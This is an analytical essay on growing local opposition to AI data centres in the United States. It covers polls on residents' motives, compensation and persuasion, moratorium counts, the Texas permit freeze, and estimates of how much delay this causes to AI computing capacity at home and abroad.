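Only 8 per cent of opponents live near a data centre, according to Fortune's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (2026). Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) attributes the polling to Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies, and treats data centres as a stand-in for wider anger about AI. This often-repeated finding is weaker evidence against NIMBYism than it looks, because neighbours usually object before a data centre is built, and most Americans don't live near one, whether or not they oppose them.

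### Do they want what it produces?

In an ITIF survey, 42 per cent of respondents supported building more data centres for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24 per cent were opposed. For training AI models, 31 per cent were in favour and 33 per cent opposed. The buildings would look much the same from the road, so the difference probably reflects views of AI rather than of the buildings' appearance.

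Change Research found a smaller effect. It told some voters that data centres power technologies such as AI, and told others only that they store and process data. National opposition was 55 per cent in the first group and 51 per cent in the second, and local opposition was almost the same in both. Perhaps most people now assume that a data centre is for AI unless they are told it has another use, such as banking.

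Dislike of AI does not seem to fully explain opposition to local data centres, since people who use AI heavily oppose them almost as much as people who don't use it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in which 64 per cent of those who had not used AI in the past month and 60 per cent of heavy users opposed a local data centre. The two groups differed more in their views of AI itself, which 54 per cent of non-users and 29 per cent of heavy users expected to harm the country.

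Those heavy users are about as close as the polls come to strict NIMBYs. But the survey had no question on whether they would accept a data centre elsewhere, and someone can use a chatbot every day and still think companies have built enough data centres.

### Water and electricity bills

When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. About a fifth cited quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share cited economic costs, such as higher bills. Worries about AI accounted for most of the rest. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 58.8 per cent said higher energy or water prices would be on their minds. About 27 per cent mentioned jobs, and a similar share mentioned tax revenue.

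Pew Research Center (2026) found that 25 per cent of Americans thought data centres were mostly good for local jobs, while 15 per cent thought they were mostly bad. For home energy costs, 6 per cent thought they were mostly good and 38 per cent mostly bad.

Fears about water use are mostly unfounded at national scale. American data centres consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons in 2023, triple the 2014 figure, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 50 gallons per person a year. A large facility could still strain a dry county's supply, and residents often can't check how much it uses. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) notes that water use at individual sites is not reported reliably or consistently. Developers can reduce water use with closed-loop or air cooling, but these systems may need more electricity.

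The effect on electricity bills is harder to judge because it depends on what new supply costs and who pays for it. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so fixed costs average $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre then buys another million megawatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $50 million a year in new plants and lines, the average falls to about $95 and existing customers pay less. If it adds $200 million, the average rises to about $109, and existing customers pay more unless the regulator makes the data centre cover the extra.

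Companies and regulators have started to address the risk that data centres will raise other customers' electricity bills. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to seek rates that cover the full cost of serving its data centres. In a Duke Energy case in North Carolina, other parties challenged how the utility divided such costs among its customers, and a proposed settlement would lead to a separate rate for very large users. Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias's newsletter, argues that data centres need not raise prices under reasonable policy. That is probably right, but residents have no guarantee that such policy will be adopted.

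More than half of Heatmap's respondents hold data centres largely responsible for rising electricity prices. Fortune puts the facilities' share of the country's electricity use at about 4.4 per cent, up from 1.9 per cent in 2018. That growth could affect prices considerably where supply is short, but it is weak evidence that data centres caused most of the rise everywhere.

Electricity bills don't necessarily decide people's views of data centres. Embold's chief executive, Mike Greenfield, thinks growing opposition is mostly about energy costs. But Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reported that in a Harvard survey of 1,000 people in November 2025, concern about quality of life was twice as important as electricity prices in accounting for support. The survey doesn't establish that this concern causes opposition, since people who dislike a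 project for some other reason may also expect it to spoil the area.

### Would payment or persuasion change their minds?

The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed more than 3,200 adults. It asked those who did not support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate would persuade them to support one. The median answer was $10,000, though 22 per cent would accept only sums above $1 million.

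About 82 per cent of the sample were non-supporters. If half of them became supporters in return for $10,000, support would rise from 18 per cent to about 59 per cent. The institute estimates that paying this sum to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. Google plans to spend $15 billion on its data centre in New Florence, Missouri, so such a payment would add less than 2 per cent to the cost, which makes O'Hare's remedy look affordable.

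But asking people to name a price encourages them to think that they have one. The Swiss surveys on nuclear waste asked for a yes or no, and offering money reduced acceptance. The amounts people asked for in Virginia also rose with income. The median was $10,000 in households earning under $75,000 and $50,000 in those earning over $150,000, so a developer who paid what people asked would save money by choosing a poor town.

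Cleaner power might also help. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) found that voters supported data centres run on clean energy by a 25-point margin. However, Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and it took the poll in early February, before much of the fall in support.

Surveys conflict on how much arguments can increase support for data centres. The Rainey Center, a policy group, tested messages in favour of them, and 42 per cent of voters said the prospect of grid upgrades made them more supportive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, cites a survey by the pseudonymous writer Cremieux in which persuasion raised support by only a few percentage points. The Rainey figures probably overstate how many people would change sides, because a strong opponent can truthfully say that a message made him "more supportive" and still vote no.

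Some people would oppose a data centre even if the site had no other use. When ITIF asked about nearby land with no other viable purpose, 49 per cent of respondents preferred to leave it empty and 33 per cent preferred a data centre.

### What the opposition is about

Mowshowitz thinks people oppose data centres partly because they dislike building things. He points to transmission lines, which he considers almost harmless but which poll nearly as badly as coal plants, even though coal plants poison the people around them. Yglesias finds the hostility to data centres unsurprising in a country that forbids mid-rise flats on much of its most sought-after land.

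ITIF's comparison of ten kinds of local development only partly supports the idea that opposition to data centres reflects a general dislike of building. Power plants and electrical infrastructure came second from the bottom, with 35 per cent in favour and 33 per cent against. But new housing had a net score of +43, solar farms +25 and warehouses +21, while data centres scored −20. If people simply disliked building, data centres would not score so much lower than other development. That dislike is also unlikely to have grown enough in nine months to explain Heatmap's results. It may explain opposition at hearings better than opposition in polls, since neighbours block a lot of housing that most people say they want.

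Mowshowitz thinks people also distrust AI, large technology companies and big money, and that data centres combine all of these. He attributes the speed of the change mainly to people following one another and to AI becoming much more visible, while developers have had to move into less welcoming places.

The case that people are rejecting AI itself rests partly on an experiment at Virginia, which compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of those other facilities, but judge a data centre proposal by what they think of the AI industry. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Harvard survey, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, telling the university's Salata Institute that Americans judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects.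 He was describing opinion in November 2025, when 40 per cent of respondents supported a local data centre and 32 per cent opposed it. Opinion may have changed since then, so both conclusions could have been right when they were reached.

Annenberg's results don't fit this reading well. Local opposition rose by 12 points between the spring and summer of 2026, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same. Growing dislike of AI therefore can't explain the rise. An older dislike might, if people had only recently found a way to act on it, such as pressing a town council to refuse a data centre. Councils have no say over whether a company releases a new model.

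In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier and Sanders accept that opposing a data centre may feel like the only tangible way to object to AI. They give more weight to the argument that companies use a town's land and energy, create very few jobs and take the profits elsewhere. They also claim that opposition is fiercest in lower-income communities, although Gallup found no meaningful difference by income.

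Yglesias thinks most of the complaints are overblown, but he accepts that cities and states grant data centres tax breaks in a way that looks corrupt even when it isn't, and that the facilities raise carbon emissions. He proposes a carbon tax on data centres. If the dispute is about how the benefits and costs are shared, a tax or a payment to residents should settle much of it, provided people believe they will get the money.

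The journalist Jasmine Sun visited towns in Wisconsin and Michigan to ask people about their fights over data centres. Residents told her they did not believe the promises about cooling systems, tax revenue or jobs. Many in Wisconsin remembered the promises of the electronics maker Foxconn, and had learned from them to distrust both technology companies and their own local governments. Developers had asked officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, which residents saw as a sign of bribery. Larger offers sometimes made people more suspicious. Several activists said they were not against technology, but did not want their town to suffer for a race between billionaires.

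Sun's conversations are good evidence of how distrust works, but not of how common it is. In November 2026, Koyama and colleagues tried to measure the arguments on a larger scale, using 798 Reddit posts and 102,328 comments. Two reviewers labelled 300 posts as for, against or neutral, and the researchers then had an AI model, DeepSeek v3.1, label them all. After correcting for chance, the model's agreement with the reviewers was about 83 per cent as high as their agreement with each other.

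The study classed 246 posts as opposing data centres and 96 as supporting them. The opposing posts drew 8.5 times as many comments as the supporting ones. Of the opposing posts, 42.8 per cent were mainly about scarce resources and 34.2 per cent about secrecy and contested approvals. Another 13 per cent were calls for political action such as a pause, and 8 per cent were about who would benefit and who would pay.

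The researchers acknowledge that Reddit users are not a sample of the towns concerned. Their labelling rules also counted any post that expressed concern about water or electricity as opposition, along with news of a rejected project. They then grouped the model's explanations of its labels, not the posts themselves. Resources may therefore have ranked first partly because the rules defined worry about resources as opposition. The share for secrecy is less affected by this and gives Sun's account some support.

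Koyama and colleagues recommend publishing tax deals before officials approve a project, setting a consultation period and limiting confidentiality agreements. These measures would cost a developer far less than $10,000 per resident, but the researchers leave it to later studies to test whether the measures change anyone's mind.

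## Whether local resistance slows AI scaling

Noah Smith, who in 2023 blamed local vetoes for much of what America fails to build, argued in August 2026 that data centre bans in a few states would hardly affect AI (*Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, Noahpinion). A data centre in Texas can run models as well as one in New York, so New York's pause would mostly send the business to Texas. But Texas had just announced a pause too. Smith thought that if nearly every state followed, the country would lose its main source of growth, many jobs and part of people's retirement savings.

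He also thinks limits on data centres could do some good in the long run. As long as computing power is scarce, its owners will use it for whatever pays best and leave other work to people, even work that AI could do better. But people and data centres both need energy. If AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until many people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith compares this to the fate of horses, which lost out once the land and labour they needed were worth more in other uses. Governments could redistribute the income from AI, or they could reserve energy for people, partly by limiting data centres.

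Local resistance slows AI scaling only if residents stop projects that developers then fail to replace in time. Permission to build must also be harder to get than chips, electrical equipment or money, and AI companies must make do with less computing power instead of finding it abroad.

### How many projects opponents stop

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, tracks contested projects. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 that local opposition blocked or delayed in three months, worth about $130 billion, roughly the total for all of 2025. In the second quarter the tally was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). That was more than half of the large projects the group began tracking that quarter, though this share is too high if the group learns of many projects from news of protests.

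Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, found problems with the group's first report, which had counted $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed over two years. Ordinary construction permitting or changes in regulation had caused many of the delays. Several large projects on the list had no local opponents, and their developer had withdrawn one plan and filed a similar one nearby. The 2026 totals may have the same weaknesses.

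Adding up the full value of delayed projects also exaggerates the loss, because it treats a delay like a cancellation. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $178 million. That is less than 2 per cent of the roughly $10 billion the data centre is worth over its life.

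Counts of local moratoriums are even harder to interpret. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) put the number at 100 or more in late July 2026, while Davis and Olson's *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026) put it at more than 300 at the end of October. Moratoriums passed in the three months between them can't explain the gap, because the survey that Davis and Olson use lists 173 new ones in June alone, before the Brookings count, compared with 8 in June 2025. Brookings may have missed many small towns. Some counts also include permanent bans, as the title of The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* suggests, and totals depend on whether they include expired moratoriums.

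Many of these moratoriums block no pending projects. Boise, Idaho, had no applications for "mega data centers" when it adopted a moratorium on them on 10 November 2026, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Such a ban still removes a possible host city, but a developer needs only one place that will accept its project.

In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against development, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026). In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data centre of up to 1.4 GW, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it (Herrera, 2026, *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem*). The recall does not in itself cancel the project.

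### How much capacity will be late

The research firm SemiAnalysis assessed which individual projects the moratoriums would delay. In September 2026 it estimated that about 20 GW of planned capacity was in areas with local restrictions but that only 1.5 GW faced delay. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) explains that most of the other projects were already protected from the new rules or would not need the affected approval until the pause had expired. By mid-October the estimate had risen to 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

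The 2.3 GW estimate comes from only three projects, so one more campus the size of Meta's in Piqua would raise it by more than half. It also covers only places with moratoriums, and not councils that refuse a single rezoning, so it probably understates the total effect of resistance.

The website Live in the Future gives a much larger figure of 38 GW "stranded" by moratoriums, zoning fights and ballot measures, or 11 per cent of the total. That implies a total of about 345 GW, more than three times what SemiAnalysis expects to open in the United States in 2027 and 2028 together. It must include many projects that developers would not have finished by then anyway, so SemiAnalysis's project-by-project figure is a better guide to what will open late.

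Most of the data-centre capacity due in 2027 is probably safe from local opposition. SemiAnalysis expects 33.8 GW to open that year in its top 20 states, and builders have already started on about three-quarters of it. It expects another 62.2 GW nationally in 2028, but builders have not started on most of that.

Barkin and colleagues worry much more about states that stop issuing permits than about states that attach conditions to them. A developer can meet conditions by paying for a grid upgrade or changing the cooling design, but it can't get a permit if the state has stopped issuing them. New York's pause, which Jackson and Bernard (2026) describe in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, began on 14 July 2026 and can last up to a year. SemiAnalysis estimates that the pause has delayed nearly 1 GW of capacity, under 2 per cent of what it expects nationally in 2028. Oregon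 has stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centres until July 2027.

More pauses may follow. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's finding that 12 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported bans or moratoriums. The most important of the 12 won in Texas.

### What a pause in Texas could do

In August 2026 the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection. He also paused approval of new connections during the audit, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centre projects. This order also affected developers who had planned to generate their own power instead of using the grid, because gas turbines need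 an air permit.

The permit freeze lasted about eight weeks. Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would lift the freeze as soon as voting was over. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, and one of the first went to a gas plant of about 750 megawatts for SpaceX's proposed data centre at Starbase. The grid operator plans to publish the audit's findings on 10 December.

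Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. During the campaign she promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. She can replace Abbott's directives without waiting for legislators to act. The regular session ends on 31 May, and new laws would generally take effect on 1 September, so her moratorium could last a little over seven months. It could also be much shorter, or never start. Since winning, she has told CNN that she does not hate data centres, only "the way they are taking advantage of Texas".

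Texas accounts for close to 30 per cent of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2028. In the worst case, every project in the state would open eight months late. If completions were spread evenly over the year, the two-thirds due between May and December would slip into 2029.

capacity due in Texas in 2028 = 30% × 62.2 GW ≈ 18.7 GW

capacity that slips into 2029 = 18.7 GW × 8/12 ≈ 12.4 GW

That is a fifth of the national total for 2028, so the United States would end that year with the capacity it would otherwise have had in mid-October.

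The result depends on the assumptions. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites CNN's lower figure of a quarter for Texas's share of planned AI building. Many projects will also already have permits or some slack in their schedules. The last row of the table assumes that a pause delays one in ten Texas projects, close to SemiAnalysis's October figure for areas with local moratoriums.

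| Texas's share of 2028 capacity | Texas capacity that slips | Length of delay | Moved into 2029 | Share of national total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All | 8 months | 12.4 GW | 20% |
| 25% | All | 8 months | 10.4 GW | 17% |
| 30% | All | 4 months | 6.2 GW | 10% |
| 30% | One-tenth | 8 months | 1.2 GW | 2% |

A statewide freeze is harder to avoid than a town's moratorium, so the true figure for a long pause is probably well above the one in the last row. Pauses in other states could raise it further. Before the election, SemiAnalysis estimated that about 30 GW was due in 2028 in states where at least one candidate for governor wanted a pause, including Texas. If all of it slipped by eight months, 20 GW would move into 2029, or about a third of the national total.

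### Chips, equipment and money

A late permit delays a data centre only if everything else is ready, so the figures for Texas also assume that projects would otherwise have opened on time.

*Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that power and other constraints are delaying more projects than moratoriums are. In the spring of 2026, a claim spread that half of that year's American data centre capacity faced delay or cancellation. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes the figure and traces it to a Bloomberg article about reliance on Chinese electrical parts, which has little to do with local opposition.

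Some projects face several problems at once, and nobody can say how much of a delay each one causes. Davis and Olson report that Oracle took steps to protect itself from the cost of delays to Project Jupiter, a $165 billion project in New Mexico that faces local opposition, permitting trouble and a power shortage. Overall, they judge that opposition and regulation have created isolated bottlenecks but have not stopped the data centre boom. They count 181 data centres under construction and another 539 planned.

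SemiAnalysis's forecasts might be too high, since it expects a huge acceleration. Nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), although Axios and SemiAnalysis may not count the same facilities. The investor Brad Gerstner thought about 25 GW would open worldwide in 2027, while SemiAnalysis was forecasting 43 GW. If he is right, ordinary shortages could keep 18 GW from opening that year, more than a Texas pause would in the worst case. But Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, reply that just 40 campuses at an advanced stage of construction will supply more than 24 GW, so his figure looks too low. They think chips could run short instead.

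AI scaling may slow even without local opposition, because larger investments take longer to complete. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning an investment and using it. A company can rent a few chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors who want to see returns before they spend more must then wait longer each time. On the 2025 trend, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay that to about 2035.

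The forecast now looks too pessimistic about investors' patience. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put spending by the largest American technology companies at some $670 billion in 2026, about 2 per cent of GDP. The estimates of construction times are more useful here, because they suggest that waiting for new chip factories would eventually delay companies longer than any pause states have adopted so far.

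Local opposition could slow building even in towns that welcome data centres, if investors lend less or charge more because they expect bans. On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterms, an index of chip companies' shares fell 12.2 per cent, according to Sean (2026), in *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing*. The bank UBS estimated that about 30 per cent of the capacity due in America in 2028 was at risk of a pause. But one day's trading is weak evidence that opposition affects funding, and investors had other reasons to worry. At the end of November Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a personal newsletter, reported that Anthropic was handing back chips and SpaceX was cutting the rent on its chips. If that continues, weak demand may limit building more than a lack of permission does.

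Delay costs developers so much that they have good reason to pay to avoid it. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre $543 million, compared with $441 million for a doubling of its electricity price and $338 million for the loss of typical state tax incentives. The developer could therefore pay a median-sized county's residents the $240 million that the Virginia survey implied and still save money if the payment prevented a year's delay. The model does not separate delays caused by neighbours from delays in getting a grid connection, so it cannot show how much of the cost is due to local opposition.

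### Whether the computing would move abroad

Even if resistance reduced building in the United States, companies could build elsewhere. The Carnegie model compares the value of the same data centre in ten countries, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest. A one-year delay would put the United States fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

The ranking measures how profitable one data centre would be, not how many a country could host. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing, and the European Union had less than 5 per cent. Finding room abroad for 12 GW at short notice would be hard. A war in the Middle East could also delay projects in the Emirates.

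Moving a project abroad also takes time. A large project needs about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates and 24 in the United States. A Texas data centre a year from completion would open in 20 months if the state paused it for eight, still sooner than a replacement in the Emirates approved the day the pause began. A temporary pause would therefore move few projects that are well under way, but companies choosing sites for the 2030s might well go abroad if they expected more pauses.

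Chips make up most of a data centre's cost and usually arrive near the end of construction, so a company whose building is delayed can install them in another with spare power. If chip production limits the world's computing power, local resistance mainly affects where the chips go. But if the world is short of buildings with power, some chips will sit in warehouses and the world will have less computing power.

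### Opposition as a brake on AI

Some politicians would welcome slower growth in AI computing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to pause AI data centres with peak loads above 20 megawatts until Congress passes comprehensive legislation on AI's safety and economic effects. Brookings reports that the bill has gained little support, partly because members of both parties fear losing the lead in AI to China.

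Local vetoes already exist, which is an advantage for people who think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but they are a poor substitute for a national pause. A town's ban does not affect data centres that are already running, and it applies equally to a company training a risky model and one storing photographs. AI companies can also protect their most ambitious work when computing power is short. Epoch AI pointed out in its forecast that companies could keep expanding training runs for a year or two by giving those runs a larger share of their existing computing power. The shortage would first affect other uses, such as smaller experiments or serving customers.

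The effect on safety also depends on where the computing goes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so catastrophic accidents would be more likely if those governments led the AI race. That is a reason to worry about data centres moving to the Gulf, but much less so about moves to Finland or Canada. Even the worst case for Texas would leave American computing about ten weeks behind at the end of 2028. The extra time might help regulators a little, but only if they were already close to agreeing on rules.

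Local bans also do little for Smith's long-run aim of keeping energy affordable for people. A data centre that moves to another state still buys gas in much the same market and may still draw on the same grid. To reserve energy for people, the government would have to limit data centres' energy use nationwide.
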